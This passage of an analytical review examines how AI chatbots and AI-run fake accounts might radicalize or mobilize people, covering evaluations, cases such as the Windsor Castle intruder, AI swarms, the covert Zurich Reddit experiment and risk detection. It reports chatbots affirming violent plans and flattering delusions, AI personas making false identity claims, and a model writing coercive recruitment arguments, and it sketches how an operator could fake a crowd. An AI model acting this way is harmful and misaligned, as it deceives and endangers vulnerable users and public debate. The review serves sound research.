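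A chatbot fails a scenario when a majority of judges fail it. Rice told Jankowicz that the team didn't require unanimity because people disagree about what counts as harm this early. Some people who complain angrily about a group are just venting, and treating them all as future terrorists would be insulting and useless. The majority rule is sensible, but under it a conversation that nearly half of the judges considered dangerous gets the same pass as one that worried none of them. Developers should therefore look at how the judges split as well as the final score.

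### Played users and real ones

ISD's analysts and Elevate's simulated users had no beliefs at stake, so their conversations show how models respond to someone who talks like an extremist, but not how those responses would affect a real person.

A simulated user is also unusually persistent. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model, Kimi K2, followed instructions to play a troubled user, and research assistants copied its messages by hand into ChatGPT. They scored every reply for eight behaviors, including pushback and the reinforcement of delusions. Unlike a real person, a simulated user never gets bored or has to leave the conversation. If it is instructed to keep pushing, even an excellent reply may not calm it down. Such tests could therefore exaggerate how often conversations escalate.

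These tests could also miss real harm. Ten prompts is a short conversation for someone who talks to a companion every night, and no role-played user has a year of shared memories with it. A reply that an analyst scored 2 for risk might still harm a man who had just lost his job.

Researchers could test this loop by recruiting ordinary people with a real grievance, such as a dispute with a landlord, and randomly assigning them to a validating or a balanced chatbot for a month. This would avoid the ethical problem of giving a resentful teenager an extremist chatbot. If the loop works as its proponents describe, the people using the validating chatbot should describe their landlords in harsher terms each week and become quicker to blame landlords in general.

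As with loneliness, the risk also depends on where a person would otherwise turn. A man who asks ChatGPT why women get all the breaks will probably hear some disagreement, but he would hear very little on a forum for men who hate women. If he would otherwise have talked to his brother, the chatbot might be the worse choice.

### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had an AI girlfriend, a Replika companion he called Sarai. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes his fantasy that he was an avenging Sith Lord, a type of villain in Star Wars, and that Sarai was an angel. He was later convicted of treason.

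Evidence at Chail's 2023 sentencing indicates that Sarai, his Replika chatbot, did not supply the plan. Chail said he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of unarmed Indians. He joined Replika only about three weeks before the break-in, after he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. The judge found that he had begun acting on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic.

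Sarai, Chail's Replika chatbot, affirmed his plan. When he said he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this wise. Dukić and colleagues write that these exchanges helped turn a private fantasy into a belief that the killing would be moral, though Replika never explicitly advocated terrorism. That attributes a lot to a few weeks of conversation, given that the plan already existed. Sarai may have strengthened his resolve, and an alarmed reply might have weakened it, but nobody can know whether he would have stayed at home if it had responded differently.

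The case is also an imperfect example of an AI cultivating group identity. Chail's group grievance was about a massacre a century earlier, and he brought it to the conversation himself. Sarai encouraged him by expressing love and admiration, and did not need to pose as a member of a group he identified with.

### Other violent cases

Affirmation also seems to best describe what happened to Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old Connecticut man who killed his mother in 2025 because he believed she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. Allen reports that a chatbot Soelberg called Bobby allegedly fed his paranoia. His delusion concerned one person and had no political cause.

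Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with a long history of mental illness, was deeply attached to a ChatGPT persona named Juliet. He came to believe that OpenAI had murdered her to eliminate conscious models, and police shot him dead after he came at them with a knife. His attachment made Juliet's supposed loss a grievance, which is a different process from a chatbot persuading him to hate OpenAI.

In two cases, a chatbot allegedly supplied a violent idea rather than just agreeing with the user. A lawsuit filed in Texas in December 2024 claims that a Character.AI bot told a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. In France, a 17-year-old accused of planning a jihadist attack says that ChatGPT partly radicalized him. Both accounts may be unreliable, because a lawsuit presents one side's case and a teenager facing terrorism charges has an obvious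 reason to blame a chatbot.

In many other cases the chatbot was mainly a tool. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence. This is a different risk from changing what people believe, but the two are sometimes hard to separate. According to ASIS International, a 16-year-old in Finland spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at his school in 2025. He evidently had the idea already, but spending months improving the arguments for it might have made him more committed.

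Allen counted only two potentially political cases by December 2025, Chail's and the French teenager's. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by then, so the rate is tiny even if most cases never became public. Cases also attract attention because a chatbot was involved. Investigators who find thousands of messages to an AI on an attacker's phone have a detailed record of that relationship, but often a much poorer record of what his friends said to him.

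Allen compares these cases to that of John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981 after becoming obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*. Almost everyone who saw the film was unaffected. Unlike a film, a chatbot responds to the person and adapts its answers to their delusion. Allen therefore considers radicalization by chatbot exceedingly rare but still much likelier than radicalization by film. That sounds right, although two or three cases are too few to measure the difference.

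### Terrorist chatbots and ordinary ones

The most prominent warning about bots built to radicalize people comes from Jonathan Hall, a senior barrister who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) recounts that Hall made AI the theme of his annual report in July 2025. He warned of the "terrorist chatbot", which extremists would create to draw people into their beliefs. A recruit could then radicalize himself by talking to it, without meeting a recruiter.

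Building a terrorist chatbot would not be difficult. Gab's Arya is not one, but it shows that a small company can release a strongly ideological bot to the public. Apple and Google began offering Gab's AI app in their stores in February 2026, although both had banned its social media app in 2017. An extremist group might not need its own model. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathetic and coercive arguments when asked to persuade a user to join ISIS. The study measured whether models would try to persuade, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone would join.

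Allen replies that the nearer danger is an ordinary chatbot that flatters a disturbed user until he is convinced. Dukić and colleagues agree and cite Hall's report, saying he sees a potentially greater risk in mainstream models. But Allen says Hall gave priority to purpose-built bots and only briefly mentioned the "susceptible loners" who might fall for one-to-one radicalization.

According to ISD's figures, Arya gave high-risk replies 90% of the time and the mainstream systems 3.3% of the time, making Arya roughly 27 times as likely to give one. The mainstream systems very likely still produce more high-risk replies in total, because they have far more users and would need only about 27 times as many conversations of this kind to match Arya. Many of Arya's users also presumably shared its politics already.

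A count of replies does not measure how harmful they are, though. A mainstream chatbot usually goes along with the user's own story, but a bot built for a cause can name the same enemy to every user, as a movement does. Such a bot could also pick out the few serious prospects among thousands of curious strangers and pass them to a human recruiter, which none of the chatbots in these cases appears to have done.

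## Simulated crowds and political mobilization

A bot built for a cause talks to people one at a time, but a simulated crowd of AI accounts, which some researchers call an AI swarm, may never talk to the person it is meant to influence. That person only has to read what look like their neighbors' opinions and conclude that "people like us" think this way.

### How an operator could fake a group

One operator who wanted to turn a whole town against a planned bike lane could use AI software to run accounts for an invented baker, retired bus driver and young mother, each with a past, a way of writing and a memory of their earlier posts. For a few weeks, they would chat about football and lost cats in the town's online group. When the council published its plan, the baker would complain about deliveries and the bus driver about traffic, while the mother would say she had supported the lane until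 she saw the drawings. The software would then check which complaint drew the most replies from real residents, and the other accounts would repeat it in their own words.

A shopkeeper who changes her mind after reading ten neighbors' posts against a plan is being reasonable, because agreement is good evidence when people reached their opinions separately. If each independent neighbor who disliked the plan doubled the odds that it was a bad one, ten of them would multiply the odds by 1,024. But if one operator wrote all ten posts, they should count as one person's opinion at most, and she can't tell from the posts that they share an author.

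### The argument about malicious swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the most prominent warning. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

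Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to catch because they mostly repeated a script, and detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike. AI agents that use local slang and post at irregular hours would be harder to find. They could also map a social network to find receptive communities, test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", which Schroeder describes in UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) as "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale". They argue that people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence. An AI swarm might also encourage or discourage voting, perhaps from the edges of a social network, where mobilization often begins. Exposing the swarm wouldn't necessarily defeat it, and some operators might welcome being caught, since people who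 suspect bots everywhere also stop trusting their real neighbors.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and their main historical example is evidence against them. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that human-run operations are slow and expensive, problems that AI could fix. But if the operation failed because most people never saw the posts, writing more and better posts would only partly solve the problem.

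Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects people had predicted for AI in the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, they add that mass persuasion is inherently difficult. Because their evidence predates much stronger models, it is a poor guide to how well an AI persona can now hold a conversation, though a better one to how hard it is to get anyone's attention.

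### Operations in the real world

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, distinguishes between simple botnets, synthetic personas that people direct, and true swarms, whose agents have some autonomy. It concludes that the components of swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

Evidence that simulated crowds reach many people is even weaker. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) cites reports of covert campaigns that used language models to write comments and invent personas, some of which failed to gain traction. It is easy to document how many comments a campaign posted, but that number doesn't show how many people read them.

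The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network seems to have made little effort to attract human readers. It copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network is aimed at the software that collects text for training language models. If this works, chatbots could repeat the fake crowd's opinions to people who have never visited the websites.

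### How apparent agreement changes opinions

Research that followed Asch's experiments supports part of the theory. According to *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), people conform more when a group is larger and unanimous, but the effect tends to level off as the group grows. Half a dozen personas in one discussion might therefore produce most of the conformity that fifty could. Having thousands would help by letting them appear in many discussions at once. People should also conform more to personas they see as part of their own group, given the 1990 experiment in which people conformed far more often to their own group than to an outgroup.

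Online comments from strangers seem to have less influence. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), participants rated their position on a topic, read three comments and rated it again. On average, their positions moved only slightly, toward the middle. But the experiment was designed to test whether language models could predict people's reactions, so it didn't expose anyone to a unanimous crowd.

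*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes a game in which groups worked toward a shared description. When one participant in eight was an AI agent, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in all-human groups, but agreement did not rise steadily with the share of agents. In the one-in-eight condition, the agents seemed to move toward the humans' wording more than the humans moved toward theirs. With only three agents in that condition, this could easily be chance.

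In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) had participants in networks of 25 choose and revise statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half AI ended up less polarized than all-human ones, though the researchers call their findings preliminary. An operator who wanted more polarization would presumably give the AI agents different instructions.

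A single account can also change whom people listen to. In the election experiment by Proma and colleagues, 70% of participants who had access to the accurate bot followed it at least once, and they then tended to follow people whose views were closer to the bot's. About half of them said they had interacted with a bot, so many probably knew what it was. This bot spread accurate information, but a partisan one might attract a group of like-minded people around itself in the same way.

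Each member of a simulated crowd would probably be less persuasive than a chatbot in a private conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat elite debaters at changing opinions, mainly because it wrote long replies full of factual claims almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A persona would need similar limits to pass for a neighbor, but it would still argue as well as a trained debater and better than most neighbors.

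None of these studies tested a coordinated crowd that claims to belong to the reader's own group, which is the combination Schroeder and colleagues fear. Researchers could test it by showing people the same online discussion with two, six or twenty agreeing accounts, and varying whether the accounts seem to be fellow group members or outsiders.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the best-known test of AI personas among real people, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025 without its users' knowledge. The forum has almost four million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to a reply that makes them reconsider.

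The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how the system worked. It skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the others to one of three methods:

- The generic method gave the models only the post.
- The personalized method added the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
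- The community method used a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. The researchers say they reviewed every comment.

Personalized comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-style ones 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users' comments. Personalization therefore made almost no difference, and the version trained to sound like a regular did about half as well as the other two. This counts somewhat against the idea that fitting in with a group is what persuades people. But the community-style method used a different set of models, which could explain some of the gap.

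Many of the comments claimed a personal identity. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account wrote "as a Black man" while criticizing Black Lives Matter, and that another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed studied 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 43% made first-person identity claims, 46% referred to other people's identities, and 67% did at least one of these. They used a language model to label the comments, but found no systematic errors in a sample of 100.

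### Why the Reddit results are weak evidence

The results can't show whether posing as a member of a group helped, because the researchers didn't randomize which comments made identity claims. The released data also don't show which method produced each comment.

The comparison with humans is also weak. The 3% figure covers direct replies by ordinary users, including careless ones, whereas each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts. Nobody randomly assigned people to answer the same posts. The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts were later deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rates would be too high.

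A delta is a modest outcome because someone might award one for a single good point and keep the rest of their opinion. The summary reports no later check on what posters believed. Some members also asked how the researchers could know that the posters weren't bots themselves.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment barely tested simulated crowds. Jaidka and Ahmed's 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the AI accounts almost never appeared together. Readers saw one articulate stranger at a time rather than a false consensus.

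The experiment did show that AI accounts could take part in an active forum for months. The researchers reported that no user had raised concerns that AI was writing the comments. However, Reddit's automated spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

### The ethical objections

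The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Members had not consented to the experiment or to the profiling, and the forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments. Some members may have described painful experiences to accounts that falsely claimed similar ones. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were debating other humans.

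The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Disclosure would have made a secret experiment on this forum unworkable, but they could have asked the moderators in advance. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

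The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the researchers would not publish the results and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

### Exposure and acceptance

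To be persuaded by a message, a person has to receive it and then accept it. Most experiments pay people to receive the message and measure only acceptance. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

In their first experiment, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, or discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support for the policy by roughly 13 percentage points at first and 5 points after five weeks. Half of the chatbots claimed to be human, which made no measurable difference. The experiment measured only attitudes.

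Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to persuade one person outside a survey:

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

For a chatbot, they assumed the whole five-point effect would carry over to real life. For a video advertisement, they assumed only 1% of it would, because people pay less attention to advertisements outside a survey. This left the advertisement with an effect of 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000.

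| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, found through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, found through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage depends on that 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues surveyed. At the median estimate of 14%, the advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers chose the low figure because real campaigns usually have tiny effects, and they acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbot. Their "persuaded voters" are people who changed their minds about college fees, which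 is very different from changing their vote.

Finding enough people to talk to a chatbot is also difficult. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, of whom a chatbot could persuade about 5,500. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million viewers and persuade about 21,000. Chen and colleagues estimated that Meta advertisements shown to 130 million adults might persuade 57,000, but this estimate assumes that the public would respond as readily as the few thousand people in their test.

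Models have become more persuasive since then. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers from a British canvassing firm did. But among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez and colleagues' hidden campaign for or against basic income also suggests that exposure is the main obstacle. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that was secretly biased in its favor. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the eight-week campaign, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A concealed slant can evidently work if people are certain to discuss the subject. Forcing a subject on them risks detection, however. People noticed in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok started bringing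 up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

A simulated crowd would avoid part of this problem, because people can come across it while scrolling, without agreeing to a conversation. Chen and colleagues say that flooding social media might prove cheaper than using chatbots, but they didn't test it. People glancing at a post are even less attentive than people talking to a chatbot, so any estimate of the effect would have to be reduced, as they did for the advertisement. Without a measured effect, we can infer little about the cost of persuading anyone from the low price of generating posts.

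### From opinions to action

The best evidence that AI can mobilize people comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. Only people who entered their name and email address and submitted the petition counted as having signed.

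The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, it also led participants to give £0.08 more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition.

How much a version of the conversation changed people's opinions was essentially uncorrelated with how much it increased signing, though with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, a modest link could have gone undetected. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points). The most effective strategy for getting signatures combined all the others (23.7 points).

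One of the eight strategies encouraged participants to see themselves as people who act on their values. This made them more likely to sign, but it wasn't among the three most effective strategies. It appealed to personal character rather than group membership, so participants weren't told that "people like us" were signing.

The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. A bot that speaks for a party or a church attracts mostly people who already agree with it, so it would have a good audience for mobilization.

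The separate comparison of AI with professional canvassers also used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. This may not matter to a campaign, since signing a petition or voting takes only a moment and the campaign can send its message the day before.

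However, the researchers had paid participants to have the conversation, and signing a petition or giving away pennies from a bonus is easy. Both acts belong near the bottom of McCauley and Moskalenko's action pyramid. Attending a protest can take a whole day and may lead to arrest. A simulated crowd might make people more willing to attend by giving the impression that thousands of others are going, but neither experiment included a crowd.

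The two experiments did not measure turnout or protest either. Velez and colleagues' trial, which came closest to the US midterm elections of November 2026, involved registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and ended about a month before election day. But it measured opinion about basic income, and the "vote" in its analysis was a hypothetical one on a monthly payment. American states keep public records of who voted, so researchers running a similar trial could check whether participants voted instead of relying on their word.

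## Detecting risk and responding in the conversation

A company that runs a chatbot has a written record of what its users say about their groups and grievances. It could search that record for users at risk of committing violence and train the chatbot to answer them in ways that help. Researchers have had some success in changing what people believe, but much less in identifying dangerous users or changing how people behave.

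### Estimating fusion from text

Psychologists usually measure identity fusion with a questionnaire, which is impractical for monitoring millions of users. In *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, Wright, An and Ahn (2025) tried to estimate people's answers from their writing instead.

They reasoned that strongly fused people write about themselves and their group in similar ways, so words for one should fit where the writer used words for the other. Their software hides certain words in a text and uses a language model called ModernBERT to estimate how likely other words are to fill the gaps. If someone writes "My church carried me through the divorce", the software can hide "church" and check how well "family" would fit. It calculates four figures:

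- kinship: how well family words fit where the writer mentioned the group
- self for group: how well "I" and "me" fit where the writer mentioned the group
- group for self: how well words for the group fit where the writer wrote "I" or "me"
- overlap: a combination of self for group (a) and group for self (b)

The formula for overlap is a harmonic mean:

overlap = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

If a is 0.04 and b is 0.01, the overlap is 0.016, while an ordinary average would be 0.025. The formula gives a high result only when both a and b are high, which is consistent with the theory that fusion works in both directions.

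The software combines word counts from earlier measures of group loyalty, the output of a classifier trained to sort texts into low, medium and high fusion, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A program made up of many decision trees uses these to produce the score. Its decisions depend mostly on the embeddings, and nobody knows exactly what they detect, so a user who asks why the software flagged him might not get a useful answer.

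The original data came from 871 Americans who wrote for six to eight minutes about their country, religion or university and also completed the verbal fusion scale. On essays held back for testing, the estimated and actual scores had a rank correlation of .63, and the estimates were off by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the software sorted essays into three levels, its F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.26 for always guessing the most common level. Its F1 score was lower (0.58) for highly fused writers, the group that matters most for detecting danger.

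Wright and colleagues also report improving the prediction of violence risk by more than 240%. The task was to sort passages from 15 manifestos into violent, extreme and moderate. The older method scored 0.18, no better than always guessing the same category, and the new one scored 0.62. But retraining the older method raised its score to 0.53, so the fusion measures account only for the rise from 0.53 to 0.62. Passages from the same manifesto could appear in both the training and test data, so the software may have partly learned to recognize authors. Sorting manifestos is also much easier than identifying a future attacker among people who have never written one.

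### The 2026 follow-up

*Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) tested the score on people outside the United States. One sample had 85 people from Britain and Singapore who had described a religious conversion or renewal of faith. The researchers tried six minimum lengths for the answers, which left between 21 and 58 people. The score's rank correlations with the fusion scale ranged from .31 to .55 and were generally higher for longer texts.

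The other sample consisted of interviews with 33 churchgoers in Singapore. The correlation was .37 for whole interviews and .31 for shorter passages. With so few people, the true correlation for whole interviews could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about .6. The score evidently measures something related to fusion in new settings, but not accurately enough to judge an individual.

The researchers then applied it to 18 manifestos and similar texts, nearly all by people who had committed violence. They classed 14 writers as driven by ideology and four as driven by personal grievances such as bullying or rejection. The grievance texts scored slightly higher than the ideological ones, although the researchers had expected them to score lower because their writers had no obvious group to fuse with.

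Wright and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of fusion. They suggest that ideologues describe their group as family, while aggrieved attackers project their view of themselves onto others. That is possible, but the score may instead reflect something that long, angry texts have in common. None of the writers of these texts had completed a fusion scale for the study, so the researchers had nothing to check the scores against.

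CulturePulse, a company in Slovakia, funded the follow-up. Lane is the company's chief executive, Shults is its chief research officer, and Wright is an intern there. All three recommend that social media companies use the score to narrow their search for violent users, which could help CulturePulse's business. The findings could still be right, and the software is published so that others can test it, but a large independent trial would be more convincing.

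### The base-rate problem

Even a far better test would struggle to find future attackers, because there are so few of them. Suppose a chatbot has one million users, ten of whom will turn violent, and a test catches 90% of those ten but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will turn violent | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Will not turn violent | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

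The chance that a flagged user will turn violent is 9 ÷ (9 + 10,000), or about one in 1,100. That is about 90 times the chance for an average user, which is only one in 100,000. For half of the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 111,000.

Human reviewers would help. If they also recognized 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about eight true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This calculation is optimistic, because reviewers reading the same angry messages would probably make some of the same mistakes as the software. They would also have to review the conversations of 10,000 out of every million users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already can't keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages.

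Repeating the test would wrongly flag more people. If it ran weekly and its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag about 41% of harmless users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, such as novelists who write about terrorism.

Suicide risk is a more promising target for detection. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). Among a million users, the invented test would correctly flag 1,350 of the 1,500 such people and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so roughly one alarm in eight would be true. The test would also detect something present in the conversation instead of predicting a future act, and a false alarm might do no more than show the user an unwanted helpline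 number.

### Police, privacy and stigma

A false alarm about violence can harm a user much more. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. She may have been dangerous, but people who hear about such cases could become less willing to tell a chatbot about their violent thoughts, even if they want help.

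Failing to report someone can be worse. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, apologized to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge because the company had banned an account without alerting the police. A case like that gives a company a strong incentive to report more people, since the public hears about the attacker the company failed to report but rarely about the harmless users it did report.

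Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the figure. Without knowing how many conversations reviewers examined, or what the police found, outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few. The figure does suggest that OpenAI doesn't refer everyone its software flags to the police. According to Gizmodo, human reviewers look at conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, and can contact the police if they see an imminent threat.

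A specific threat is better grounds for a report than a high fusion score, because the user has at least said something threatening. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people also discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, and says the company trains ChatGPT to recognize the difference. Fusion, by contrast, is common and usually harmless, so a list of highly fused people would include millions of ordinary patriots.

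It would also include many devout people, who normally call fellow worshippers brothers and sisters. If the police questioned a Muslim because he wrote warmly about his mosque, he would have a real grievance and might reasonably conclude that his group was under threat. Grievance and a sense of threat both contribute to radicalization, so careless detection could create some of the risk it was meant to reduce.

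A stored score would be a privacy risk even if the company never reported anyone. Governments already ask for chatbot records. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for user content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Those numbers are small for a product with so many users, but a record of users' loyalties would give governments a new reason to ask. Wright and colleagues warn that their score could help authoritarian regimes single out vulnerable people or groups, and say that it should support human judgment rather than replace it.

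### The same score in a recruiter's hands

A movement could use fusion scores to choose whom to approach. It could run the public software on forum posts and send its most emotional appeals to people who already write about the cause as if it were family. A company could use the scores to find customers fused with its brand, and a campaign could use them to find supporters who would donate more than they can comfortably afford.

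The base-rate problem would hardly affect recruiters. They can look for a common trait, strong attachment to a group, whereas the police are looking for perhaps one person in 100,000. A recruiter who misjudges someone also loses only a message. The score's modest accuracy could therefore be good enough for manipulating people, even though it is too low to justify accusing them.

This danger is hypothetical for now. Personalization has added little to AI persuasion in experiments, and nobody seems to have tested whether a fusion score would add more. Even so, a company can help vulnerable users without keeping a permanent ranking of them, because the chatbot can respond to what a user has just said. If it wrongly guesses that someone is at risk, that person gets unneeded support rather than a police visit.

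### Replies that may help

Consider again the man who missed a promotion and says that his company no longer promotes men. A helpful reply might be:

> Being passed over hurts, especially if nobody explained why. But one decision doesn't show that the company has stopped promoting men. Has it promoted any this year? You could ask your manager what you'd need for the next opening. It might also help to talk it over with someone who knows you and your manager.

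In this reply, the chatbot acknowledges his disappointment without agreeing with his explanation. It asks about evidence that could prove him wrong, gives him something practical to do, and points him to someone who might disagree with him. It also leaves open the possibility that he did suffer discrimination, because it can't rule that out from one side of the story.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests showed that a model can sympathize with a user and still disagree with him. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of people who want to hurt themselves and to direct them to help. But the company admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, where a grievance would have the most time to grow.

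A referral works only if there is someone to refer the user to. Telling an isolated man to talk to his friends may just remind him that he has none. Depending on the problem, a better suggestion would be a counselor, a trade union or a service that helps people leave extremist groups. The studies of chatbots' replies show that models can make such suggestions, but don't measure how many users follow them.

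### Conversations that correct conspiracy beliefs

The best evidence that a chatbot can talk people out of a false belief comes from research on conspiracy theories, which often blame an outgroup for secretly causing harm. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI reduced belief in these theories by around one standard deviation, and that the effect was still present two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met social or emotional needs, and that evidence therefore couldn't change them.

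In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why the conversations worked. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model condensed the description into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time across two experiments with 2,193 Americans.

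| Version | Model | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
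| One tailored message, no conversation | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI told stories, acknowledged people's feelings and asked them to think of the victims, which achieved little. Across the conversations, building rapport was not measurably linked to changes in belief. But the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points, so warmth may still help a little.

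Participants in the GPT-5.2 conversation ended at an average of 66 out of 100, still closer to belief than disbelief. About 23% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. That is impressive for one conversation, but most people still held the belief, though less strongly.

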